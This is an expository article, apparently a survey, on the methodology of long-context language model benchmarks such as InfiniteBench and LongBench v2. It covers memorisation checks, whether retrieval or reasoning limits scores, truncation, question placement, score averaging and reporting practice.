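- identify the work from its first 300 words
- fill in a missing character name in a 50-word passage
- continue the text word for word from a 60-word extract
- predict the ending from the title and a synopsis of the opening
- say what the model knows about the story, given its title, author and place of publication

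The researchers kept a story only if none of their six models showed any sign of remembering it. Running the first three tests on both the original and the altered version of an InfiniteBench novel would show how much the new names reduce a model's ability to recognize the book. Renaming has failed for a novel if a model can still identify it, for example if it recognizes *Alice in Wonderland* when Alice has another name.

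The result would probably depend on the book. *OWL* (2025) tested models' recall of passages with the names present, masked or absent, and found that models often recognised famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* but almost never recognised less prominent works. The simplest protection may be to choose obscure novels. For books that models are likely to know, *XL²Bench* (2024) replaces names, places and times and also translates the text between English and Chinese. Translation removes the exact wording but leaves the plot, so a model could still recognise the story.

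### How memory shows in written answers

Models can rarely guess an answer they have to write themselves, so a no-context score well above zero is easier to interpret than it is in multiple choice. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,225 data-analysis requests built from public notebooks that models could have seen in training. Models scored close to zero without the data files. The answers are mostly calculated results, which are hard to guess and apparently hard to recall from training.

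Models can answer many questions about well-known facts without the text. *LastingBench* removed the texts from three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and scored the written answers by exact match. GPT-4o got 41% right on HotpotQA, 35% on 2WikiMQA and 27% on MuSiQue. Some questions in the first two sets ask for a yes or no, or which of two named things came first, so guessing accounts for part of those scores. But most questions need other answers, such as a person's name, which a model can rarely guess. Each MuSiQue question links several facts in a chain, which may explain why models found them harder to answer from memory.

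Models can sometimes produce longer written answers without the text too. *BookWorm* (2024) asks models to describe and analyse characters in books. For the analyses, a model that received no part of the story scored higher on every metric than one that received passages found by a search. The researchers see this as a sign of heavy contamination. Poor search results could also have held the second model back, but the first must have got its material from somewhere other than the supplied text. Similarly, a model could write a good summary of an InfiniteBench novel without following the story, by recalling the plot from study guides and copying the new names from the altered text.

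When the names in a novel have been changed, a written answer that contains an original name is direct evidence that the model is recalling the original book. This error can't show up in multiple choice, because the original name isn't among the options.

But the absence of such errors proves little. Tighidet and colleagues found that when models got an altered reasoning question wrong, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Yet the same models did better with familiar facts. Familiarity seems to make a text easier to reason about even when the model doesn't recall the answer, although the invented names might also be harder to process. A benchmark based on famous novels could therefore overstate how well a model would handle an unfamiliar novel, even if the model got every answer from reading the text.

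### Rewriting leaked questions

*LastingBench* changes the facts instead of the names. It produces several contradictory versions of the evidence and keeps the one that conflicts most with the model's predictions. The researchers applied this to the items that showed signs of leakage in four sets of questions, which made up between 61% and 81% of each set. GPT-4o's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45%.

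Not all of that drop comes from memory. The published algorithm treats an item as leaked if the model fails any of three tests, one of which is answering a reworded question with the text available. A model would also fail that test if the question were simply hard. Rewriting can also damage an item by leaving contradictions elsewhere in the text. Scores sometimes rose after the rewriting (Qwen2.5-7B went from 23% to 33% on MuSiQue), so the new items differ from the old ones in more than how easily a model can answer them from memory.

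On HotpotQA, ten models averaged about 60% on the original questions, 45% when the program substituted a random new answer, and 41% when it chose the rewrite with the strongest conflict. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the answer at all. The last few points may be lost because models are less likely to give an implausible answer, such as Mars as the location of something they learned in training is in Dubai. A benchmark meant to test reading would do better with plausible new answers.

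## Separating finding evidence from reasoning about it

Even when a model needs the text to answer a question, it can get the answer wrong for more than one reason. For example, InfiniteBench has a question about the dress A wore at the second meeting with B. A model may fail to find that scene, or it may find every scene but miscount the meetings. Both mistakes lower the score by the same amount, but a better search tool would only help with the first.

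Testers can separate the causes by changing one part of the test at a time:

- Search instead of full text: the model reads only the passages a search step has found. If its score holds up, it wasn't gaining anything from the rest.
- Supplied evidence: the model learns where the relevant passages are. It can't blame any remaining errors on the search.
- Shuffled text: the passages stay the same but their order changes. If the score barely moves, the model was making little use of the order.
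- More reasoning: the text stays the same, but the model writes more before it answers.

### LongBench v2 with search

Bai and colleagues cut each LongBench v2 document into chunks of 512 tokens and ranked them by similarity in meaning to the query. The model then received the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 chunks, in their original order, instead of the full text.

With 64 selected chunks, or about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher than with its full window of 128,000 tokens. GLM-4-Plus also did better with 32,000 tokens, and neither model improved significantly with more. Only GPT-4o made good use of longer selections. Its best score with selected chunks came at 256 chunks and was 0.6 points below its full-text score of 50.1%.

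Both differences are small. Qwen answers about 21 more of the 503 questions correctly, which is within the margin of error if we treat the two scores as separate samples. GPT-4o answers three fewer correctly.

GPT-4o's result is also weak evidence about search. Its 256 chunks hold about 131,000 tokens, and the median document has roughly 72,000. For more than half of the questions, the program therefore retrieved the entire document and put it back in order, so GPT-4o read the same text in both conditions. Qwen's result is more informative because 64 chunks cover less than half of a median document.

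The search query contained the answer options as well as the question, so the multiple-choice format helped locate the evidence. A user who asks an open question has no options to include. The effect may be modest, because hiding the options until after the search lowered scores by only about one point in the video tests by Piercy and colleagues. Testers could measure it for LongBench v2 by repeating the search with the question alone.

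Bai and colleagues conclude that the questions "cannot be solved solely through retrieval", but their experiment doesn't show this. Even GPT-4o got only about half right with search, but the models did no better with the full text. Search may have found the right passages, and the models may have reasoned badly about them. The claim would have stronger support if a model scored high with the full text and much lower with search.

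A newer model doesn't show an advantage from reading the whole text either. In *LONGHARNESS BENCH*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol on 50 LongBench v2 questions with texts of 90,000 to 128,000 tokens. It got 31 right when it read the text directly and 34 when it worked as an agent that could search by meaning and open documents, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent cost a third less per question.

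Benchmark designers can write questions that defeat this kind of search. In one of Pham and colleagues' own tasks, the model must find the 15 of 700 memos that conflict with the others. A typical conflict appears only when the model combines facts from two other memos, and a similarity search often misses one of those memos. GPT-5.6-sol found the exact set in 44% of cases when it read the memos directly and in 6% when it worked as a search agent.

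### Supplying the evidence in LongSocialBench

LongSocialBench marks the comments that support each answer to its questions about online discussions, so Liu and colleagues could check how many of them a search found. They tried one search method that matches words and one that matches meaning, using only the question as the query. Both found about 20% of the marked comments when they returned 20 comments, and about 31% when they returned 50. With these selections, the 18 models averaged 37.2% and 39.0%, which is about what they scored with no discussion and below the 43.9% they averaged with the full discussion.

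Next, Liu and colleagues gave the models the part of the discussion that the question's author had marked as relevant. The average rose from 43.9% to 55.0%, with similar gains for strong and weak models. When the models had to predict the relevant part themselves in a separate step, the average was only 44.9%.

These models therefore lose about 11 points by failing to find the evidence. Some of that loss may come from misunderstanding the question, because marking the relevant comments also shows what a phrase such as "direct replies" covers. Even with the comments marked, the models scored 17 points below the human readers, who had to find the evidence themselves.

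With the comments shuffled, the models averaged 40.4%, 5.6 points below their average over the six question types with the comments in order. The drop is small for a benchmark about how discussions develop. Either many questions don't depend on the order of the comments, or the models weren't good at using the order to begin with. The same test would be useful for the novels in InfiniteBench. A model that scored as well with the chapters shuffled probably wasn't following the story.

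Liu and colleagues then tested finding and judging together by running Claude Opus 4.7 on 510 questions and giving it the location of the evidence, the correct label for each comment, or both. For the question about how ten replies to a billboard proposal split, the labels would mark each reply as supporting the proposal, opposing it or changing the subject.

| | Model judges the comments | Correct labels supplied |
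|---|---|---|
| Model finds the evidence | 63.1% | 81.4% |
| Location supplied | 66.7% | 98.6% |

Supplying the location adds only 3.6 points when the model has to judge the comments itself, but 17.2 points when the labels are correct, so no fixed share of errors comes from failing to find evidence. Suppose a model looks at the right comments 60% of the time and judges them correctly 60% of the time, independently. It gets both right 36% of the time. Fixing either weakness first adds 24 points and fixing the other then adds 40, so the one fixed last looks bigger.

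In this test, the labels helped more than the location in either order, but they also reveal more of the answer. A model that is told which replies count and what each one does only has to add them up. The score of 98.6% is therefore better evidence that the answer key is consistent than that the model can understand discussions.

A check of 50 errors that Claude Opus 4.7 made when it was told where the evidence was supports the same conclusion. In 60% of them, the model applied the question's criterion wrongly, for example by counting too many or too few comments as support. Another 16% involved the structure of the thread, 14% the counting rules and 10% misleading surface cues.

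### Gains from reasoning

In LongBench v2, chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of the ten open models by 3.4 points on average. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 7.6 points above GPT-4o, and o1-mini scored 8.5 points above GPT-4o-mini. The prompting comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it uses the same models with two prompts, although part of the gain comes from fewer invalid outputs. The o1 comparisons are between different models, which may differ in more than how long they reason.

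Bai and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the questions require reasoning over the text. A model that thinks longer can connect a clause on one page with an exception 200 pages later. But it can also use the time to compare the four options and reject the less plausible ones, which takes much less of the text.

The results for o1-preview offer some support for both readings. It had a substantial lead on questions about several documents, code projects and learning from a text, where the answer often depends on combining information. However, its lead over GPT-4o varied oddly with length:

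| Length of text (words) | GPT-4o (%) | o1-preview (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 53.3 | 62.6 | 9.3 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 1.1 |
| Over 128,000 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 17.9 |

Both models had windows of about 128,000 tokens, so at least a quarter of every text in the last group didn't fit. A model missing evidence has more to gain from eliminating options, which could explain o1-preview's large lead. But o1-preview may also have reasoned better about the part that did fit, and the groups contain different kinds of tasks.

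Testers could largely determine whether the gain from reasoning depends on the text by giving models only the questions and options, once with reasoning and once without. If reasoning helped as much without the text as with it, the gain would have to come from the options or from what the model learned in training.

Liu and colleagues compared several reasoning prompts on LongSocialBench. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 7.0 points when prompted to eliminate options and 4.4 when prompted to list the evidence first. With elimination it scored 63.0%, the highest of any model. This fits the second reading only loosely, because the model also had to consult the discussion to decide which options to reject.

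Ordinary chain of thought raised the average for the 18 models by only 1.1 points, with effects ranging from a gain of 11.8 for GLM-5 to a loss of 10.4 for Qwen3-32B. Extra reasoning helped most when the evidence was close together. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose by 6.7 points on comparing a reply with the comment it answers, but didn't improve on identifying how a group divides or where a long exchange changes direction.

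### Whole-text and local tasks in LongBench Pro

LongBench Pro is better evidence that reasoning does more than eliminate options, because 21 of its 25 subtasks require written answers. Chen and colleagues ran several models with their built-in reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 56.07 to 69.87 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 51.67 to 67.82. Most of these gains can't come from comparing options, but some could come from the output limit, which was 1,000 tokens without reasoning and at least 8,000 with it.

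Models without special training for reasoning gave mixed results when prompted to think step by step. Llama 3.1 405B gained 0.59 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.03, and the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B gained 11.26. The Qwen3 result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models need reasoning training to benefit much from step-by-step prompts.

The best overall scores were 73.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.61 for GPT-5. Most models did worse on longer texts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 74.50 at 8,000 tokens to 71.77 at 256,000. MiniMax-Text-01, which accepts 4 million tokens, scored 45.00, below many models with 128,000-token windows.

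Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores depended more on the kind of task than on the length of the text. All the leading models Chen and colleagues compared scored 7.32 to 10.84 points lower on tasks that need evidence from the whole text than on tasks that depend on one section. Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness in integrating scattered information.

That is plausible, but whole-text tasks usually also involve more work. Citing a source for every sentence takes more decisions than citing sources for a few, even if each decision is equally easy. A model could lose points through occasional mistakes even if it has no trouble connecting distant passages.

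Differences between task types are harder to interpret. Models averaged more than 80 on retrieving and ordering passages but 57.72 on grouping and aggregating information. The metrics exaggerate this gap, because a random order earns 50 on average in the ordering tasks.

### What makes evidence hard to find

Natural texts vary in too many ways to show exactly why a model missed something. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) uses lists of random letter strings instead. A typical list has 26,000 of these "words" and fills about 128,000 tokens. The model has to find consecutive words that meet a condition, such as five words in alphabetical order. The researchers then make the task harder in one respect at a time.

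The table gives accuracy with high reasoning effort on 100 lists per row. A near-miss is a run that would be in alphabetical order if two neighboring words were swapped.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words that each match a letter pattern | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
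| Five in order, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Five in order, with eight near-misses close to the right run | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Opus's errors in the first row were all refusals. For the other two models, alphabetical order was harder than letter patterns because it required comparing words with each other. Asking for the longest run made the task harder still, since a model can't stop at the first good candidate.

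The last two rows most clearly separate finding candidates from checking them. Both contain eight near-misses, so a model that had found all the candidates would need to make the same comparisons in each. Only the positions of the near-misses differ, yet Opus scored 1% when they were scattered and 98% when they were clustered. The researchers suggest that a cluster stands out from the rest of the list, so the model can tell where to look.

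The number of places to search also mattered more than the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words to fit 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even though it could write up to 128,000 tokens of its own. A benchmark that reports only the length of its texts doesn't account for this difficulty.

When models gave a wrong run, its first word was always wrong. Jain and Velingker infer that models fail to locate the run, rather than finding it and copying it badly. But locating the run requires comparing thousands of pairs of words, which is itself a form of reasoning. Models failed most often because they ran out of output tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 2% on the basic alphabetical task without reasoning, 62% with up to 16,000 output tokens and 92% with up to 128,000.

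A short computer program could solve all of these tasks, so they don't test understanding of meaning, but they show that finding evidence and reasoning about it aren't always separate steps. The same is true on a smaller scale when a reader looks for the second meeting between two characters, because the reader has to keep count of the meetings to recognize the right scene.

### Where the findings conflict

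Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. They used news questions that each depend on two to four facts from different articles. A search that returned ten chunks found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

They then tested three models on 50 questions. Each model had to give an answer and cite the sentences that support it.

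| | Correct answer, ten chunks (%) | Correct answer, full articles (%) | Correct answer and all evidence cited, full articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 86 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 82 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 78 | 28 |

The gap of 26 to 34 points between the first two columns is weaker evidence that search is the bottleneck than it seems. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the two conditions aren't directly comparable, because the search had to cover 609 articles, while the full-text condition contained every article with relevant evidence and only 20 others. In a second test, on scientific papers, both methods used the same 11 papers. All five models still scored higher with full text, but by only 5 to 13 points out of 100, on 38 questions.

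The difference in search area also helps explain why search did so well in LongBench v2, where it only had to look through the question's own documents. It could also return far more text, with 64 chunks of 512 tokens compared with ten of 256.

"Retrieval" also means different things in these studies. For Banerjee and colleagues, it is a search step that runs before the model sees anything. For Liu and colleagues and for Jain and Velingker, the model itself finds evidence within a text it already has. A system can therefore have a poor search tool and still use a model that reads well.

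The news questions mostly require a model to combine stated facts, so a model with the right articles usually answers correctly. LongSocialBench instead requires judgments about whether a joke counts as support or a rhetorical question as opposition, which remain difficult even after the model has found the comment.

Even in the news test, the models' reading was less sound than the title suggests. When given all the evidence, they rarely cited every relevant sentence. They may have used sentences they didn't cite, or they may have answered from only part of the evidence. The second explanation is plausible because the ten retrieved chunks contained all the facts for only 28% of the 50 questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly.

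LongBench v2 could help resolve the conflict. Testers could give models the evidence its annotators recorded and see how many of the 503 questions the models still got wrong. But that evidence isn't among the published fields, so outside researchers would first have to locate it again.

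## Running the test, combining scores and reporting them

Many long documents don't fit in a model's context window, so testers have to shorten them or leave them out. If shortening a document removes evidence, the model can't find it or reason about it. Testers also have to decide how to calculate a score and which items to count. Each of these decisions can change how models rank.

### When the text doesn't fit

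Both benchmarks cut out the middle of texts that are too long (middle truncation). Zhang and colleagues assumed that key information, such as instructions and book titles, is usually at the start or end of a prompt. That holds for instructions, but the evidence for a question about a novel can be anywhere in the book.

The table shows how much of an average-length InfiniteBench novel fits in windows of different sizes, ignoring the small amount of space the question takes up.

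| Task | Average length (tokens) | 128,000-token window | 200,000-token window | 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions, English | 184,400 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Written questions, English | 192,600 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Written questions, Chinese | 2,068,600 | 6% | 10% | 48% |

Suppose the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the book, and the book is cut to fit a 128,000-token window. If a written question about an English novel depends on one passage, there is a 66% chance that the passage remains in the input. If it depends on three passages far apart, the chance that all three remain is only 29% (0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66). For the Chinese novels, the chance is 6% for one passage and 0.4% for two.

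GPT-4 scored 23.06 on the Chinese questions, slightly more than its 22.22 on the English ones, although the share it saw of each Chinese book was only about a tenth of the share it saw of each English book. If the evidence was evenly spread through the books, answers based on the text could account for only about 6 of those 23 points. The rest would have to come from partial credit for shared characters, guesses or memory of the book. The annotators may also have asked more questions about the beginnings and ends of novels.

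Truncation also makes comparisons between models uneven. Kimi-Chat's window could hold all of an average English novel and GPT-4's only about two-thirds, so Kimi-Chat's lead on the four-option questions may come from its larger window. A larger window is an advantage for users, but the lead doesn't show that Kimi-Chat made better use of the text it was given.

LongBench v2 has 108 texts of more than 128,000 words, which are too long for a 128,000-token window. A model with a larger window doesn't always score better on them. On the official leaderboard from Bai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scores 59.3% on these texts with a 128,000-token window, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 55.7% with a million-token window. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also has a million-token window, scores 71.0%.

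Recent papers deal with long items in different ways. In its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SK Telecom cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's limit and gave its own model up to 200,000 tokens. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) reported results only for texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 each document as a file that the model could open with tools, so the whole document didn't have to fit in the context window.

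Scores from these three set-ups aren't comparable. Truncation partly tests how well a model answers when text is missing. Leaving out long items avoids that problem but removes some kinds of task almost entirely. Giving files to the model tests its use of tools as well as its reading. Testers who truncate can make their results clearer by also reporting the score for items whose full text fits in the context window of every model they compare.

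### Where the question goes

InfiniteBench's question-answering prompts and the LongBench v2 prompt put the question after the text, which can be a major advantage. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among other problems with worked solutions. In prompts of about 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they came last and 8% when they were in the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2 did equally well in both positions.

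Newer models did better, but not in every condition. All four newer models lost 16 to 56 points when the target problem was in the middle and the surrounding problems had no solutions. In the shortest prompts, repeating the target problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their normal accuracy.

The models may have struggled partly because they couldn't tell which problem to solve. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem. Each condition had only 50 problems, but the largest drops are far too large to be due to chance. A benchmark score therefore applies to the prompt layout the testers used, and may overstate how well a model will do for users who put their question before or inside a long document.

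### Averaging unlike tasks

InfiniteBench's overall score is the unweighted average of twelve task scores, which use different metrics, including accuracy, token F1, ROUGE-L and a count of correct running totals. GPT-4's average of 45.63 is therefore not the percentage of questions it got right. The three retrieval tasks account for 53% of the sum of GPT-4's twelve scores.

A task can add many points to a model's average and still have little effect on the ranking. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Kimi-Chat all scored between 97.80 and 100 on the pass key task, which adds about 8 points to each of their averages but separates them by less than 0.2. Key-value lookup scores ranged from 0 to 89 across the four models, enough to change an average by 7.4 points. The best and worst summary scores differed by only 8.84, enough to change an average by 0.7. Summaries have about a tenth of the influence of key-value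 lookup, partly because ROUGE-L scores fall in a narrow range.

One task can also decide which of two models ranks higher. Claude 2 leads Kimi-Chat overall by 37.06 to 34.73. Without the task of guessing masked names in scripts, where Claude 2 scored 46.50 and Kimi-Chat scored 11.50, Kimi-Chat leads by 36.85 to 36.20. Claude 2 may have done better on that task simply because it had memorized more of the films.

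The table shows what happens to the same results under other ways of averaging.

| What counts | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Kimi-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tasks equally | 45.63 | 37.06 | 34.73 |
| Eleven tasks, without masked names | 49.01 | 36.20 | 36.85 |
| Nine tasks, without retrieval | 28.73 | 20.38 | 18.85 |
| Five domains equally (retrieval, novels, dialogue, code, mathematics) | 39.61 | 35.42 | 28.31 |
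| All 3,946 items equally | 60.61 | 48.88 | 46.47 |
| Four novel tasks only | 31.82 | 24.96 | 31.39 |

GPT-4 comes first every time, but its lead over the second-place model varies from 0.4 to 12 points. On the novels, which are closest to ordinary reading, GPT-4 is nearly tied with Kimi-Chat. About 3 points of its 8.6-point lead over Claude 2 on the full average come from the bug-finding task, where Claude 2 probably rarely gave a valid answer.

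*LongLeader* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard that combines tasks from several benchmarks, averages the scores within each type of task and then averages those results, so that a type with many tasks doesn't dominate. It leaves out InfiniteBench's long sums because nearly all models score close to zero on them. The overall score still depends on how the tasks are grouped into types, so readers need the individual scores too.

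In newer comparisons, too, retrieval can account for most of the difference in average scores. *TailorKV* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used nine InfiniteBench tasks to compare memory-saving methods. Most of these methods have the model use only part of what it has stored about a text. With Llama 3.1 8B, SnapKV averaged 41.0 and PQCache averaged 21.5. Almost all of that gap comes from retrieval, where SnapKV scored 96.6 and PQCache scored 5.5.

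The published averages match a calculation in which two of the nine tasks are retrieval. Without those two, PQCache leads 26.0 to 25.1. The unmodified model and every memory-saving method scored 34.0 in mathematics, so that score did not distinguish between them.

The overall score in LongBench v2 is easier to interpret because it is the share of 503 questions that the model got right. But this score weights each kind of task by its number of questions. Questions about single documents make up 35% of the score, while those about tables and knowledge graphs make up less than 7%. A company that mainly works with spreadsheets would learn more from the score for the table and knowledge graph category, although that score is based on only 33 questions.

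### Why scores by length are not a curve

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 67.2% on LongBench v2 texts of under 32,000 words, 56.3% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 71.0% on longer ones. If these scores were read as a curve of accuracy against length, they would mean that the model does worse on medium-length texts and improves again on very long ones.

The more likely explanation is that the groups contain different tasks. The median length is 14,000 words for questions about single academic documents, 132,000 for translation and 167,000 for code. Suppose a model gets 80% of translation questions and 50% of academic questions right, whatever their length. Suppose also that translation questions make up 10% of the short group and 60% of the long group, and the rest are academic. The model then scores 53% on the short group and 68% on the long group, even though length doesn't affect its accuracy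 on either task.

Bai and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models within a length group. If model A leads on short texts and model B on long ones, that suggests B is better at handling length. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.7 points on medium texts, but Pro leads by 15.3 points on the longest. The second gap is 16 or 17 of the 108 questions, more than sampling error would easily explain. Most gaps within a group are much smaller and don't support such a conclusion.

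Chen and colleagues reduced the problem in LongBench Pro by giving every subtask the same number of items at each length.

### Correcting for ability on short texts

A model that is generally better will tend to lead at every length, so a high score on long texts may say little about how well it handles length itself. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, tried to separate the two. They built texts of a chosen length by mixing the relevant article with unrelated ones, and removed questions that a model could answer without the text. They then measured each model's "base ability" as its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens:

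base ability = (S₂ₖ + S₄ₖ + S₆ₖ) / 3

Their metric, LongScore, is the relative change from base ability at a longer length l:

LongScore = (S_l − base ability) / base ability

If a model scores 50 on short texts and 40 at 64,000 tokens, its LongScore is −20%. The table gives averages over eight tasks and over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| | Base ability | Average on longer texts | LongScore (%) |
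|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

The ordinary average ranks the models in the same order as base ability. LongScore puts Llama 3.1 8B first and Qwen2.5-14B last. LongScore is useful to a developer who wants to know how much a model loses as texts get longer, but less useful for choosing a model, because Qwen2.5-14B still scores twice as high as Llama 3.2 1B on the longer texts.

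In some cases, a reader can see the same thing from the ordinary score at a single length. Yang and colleagues applied LongScore to results from RULER, which moved Yi-34B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B. Yi-34B has a lower average score (86.3 versus 88.2), but its ordinary score at 128,000 tokens was already higher (77.3 versus 66.6).

The researchers warn that LongScore fluctuates when base ability is low, because the formula then divides by a small number. Multiple choice can also distort LongScore, because a model can score 25% by guessing. Suppose one model falls from 80% on short texts to 40% on long ones, and another falls from 40% to 25%. Their LongScores are −50% and −37.5%, so the second model appears to cope better. After the scores are corrected for guessing, the first model's loss is 73% and the second's is 100%.

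LongScore can't be applied properly to LongBench v2 because the benchmark's shortest texts have more than 8,000 words and no question comes with a shorter version of its text.

### What models score in 2026

The official LongBench v2 leaderboard has no entries newer than July 2025, so it includes none of the leading models of late 2026. Later scores have to come from companies and researchers who run the test themselves.

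| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported by | Date of report or leaderboard entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | 68 | Subquadratic | December 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.6 | SK Telecom | August 2026 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | SK Telecom | August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.3 | Official leaderboard | March 2025 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1 | Official leaderboard | April 2025 |
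| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | SK Telecom | August 2026 |

SK Telecom ran each model once on all 503 questions, with reasoning turned on and the official prompt and scoring program. The four models' scores are within 3.2 points (16 questions) of each other, and each score has a sampling error of about four points either way, so the results can't establish which model is best.

The top score in the table is only about 10 points higher than o1-preview's 57.7% from December 2024. The table includes no current model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so this gap doesn't show that progress on long texts has been slow.

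Some developers no longer feature these benchmarks in their announcements. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. None included LongBench, InfiniteBench or any of five other long-context benchmarks, but all four included tests of coding and agents. In a separate table, DeepSeek reported a LongBench v2 score of 51.5 for the base version of its model. That score isn't comparable with the scores of finished models that reason before they answer.

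People now use InfiniteBench mainly for its individual tasks. Stanford's long-context leaderboard includes two of them, and researchers studying ways to save memory test small models on various selections. Few people report the average over all twelve tasks, so it is of little use for comparing current models.

Models still have room to improve on LongBench v2. A model that scores 68% gets about 161 questions wrong. Based on the audit of 70 items, the answer key is plausibly wrong on up to 10% of questions. Even at that rate, flawed answers would explain less than a third of the model's mistakes, and it could still gain more than 20 points. Once models score above about 85%, someone will need to recheck the answer key before small differences between their scores are meaningful.

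### How the choice of items changes the ranking

Bai and colleagues say all the data in LongBench v2 is in English, but SK Telecom found Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses, in 87 of the 503 items. They appear in text passages, code comments and translation glossaries. The company left these items out of its main results and gave the full results in an appendix. The last column below is recalculated from the company's category scores.

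| | All 503 items (%) | 416 items without Chinese characters (%) | Six categories equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.6 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | 61.3 | 63.6 |

SK Telecom's own model, A.X K2, is third on the full set, second on the filtered set and last when the categories count equally. It got about 47 of the 87 removed items right, while the other three models got 54 to 58. The company had a reasonable argument for the filter, since the benchmark's stated design is English-only, and it disclosed the effect. Still, the filtered score alone makes A.X K2 look too good compared with GLM-5.1.

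Weighting categories equally isn't necessarily fairer, because each question about tables and graphs then counts more than five times as much as a question about a single document. A.X K2 got 14 of the 33 table and graph questions right, and Nemotron 3 Ultra got 21. That seven-question difference is enough to explain why Nemotron moves ahead.

Smaller selections make results less reliable. To improve YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window, Mehta and colleagues trained small models on the 116 LongBench v2 items with up to 32,000 tokens, then tested them on longer items. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.2% with their version and 39.7% with ordinary YaRN training. The published percentages imply that this test had about 131 questions, which makes the gap a difference of about two correct answers. The gain for a second model, Olmo3-7B, was larger, at 4.4 points. These scores can't be compared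 with the leaderboard, because the models had trained on part of the benchmark.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* used the first 200 questions in the dataset's published order. The comparison was fair because both systems answered the same questions, but their scores may differ from what they would get on all 503.

Testing on only part of a benchmark can also make sense for a particular purpose. *Moment-KV* (Jana, Nishad and Singh, 2026) used only the summaries from InfiniteBench because its method saves memory while a model writes long answers. The scores give some information about long answers, but they don't support a general claim about performance on InfiniteBench.

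### A reporting checklist

A useful report of a long-context score includes the following:

- The exact model version and its settings, including reasoning and any method used to extend the window. Qwen2.5-72B scored 39.4% in the original LongBench v2 paper and 42.1% on the leaderboard, where the testers used YaRN.
- The full prompt, the position of the question, the output limit and the program that reads the answer.
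- The largest input each model received, in tokens, with the name of the tokenizer. If the testers truncated any texts, the report should say how many and give a separate score for the items that fit.
- The items used. Anyone who reports a subset should explain how they chose it and give the score on the full set if possible.
- A score for every task, and the weights behind any average.
- The number of right, wrong and invalid answers, with a margin of error. For two models with similar scores, it helps to say how many questions only one of them got right.
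- Comparisons between models within each length group, with the mix of tasks in that group.
- The same model's score without the text.
- For written answers, the scoring code or the exact version of the LLM judge, and how well the judge agrees with people.
- Every response, if the license for the texts allows it. SK Telecom calculated its filtered scores from responses it had already collected, and outside researchers could test other selections in the same way without running the models again.
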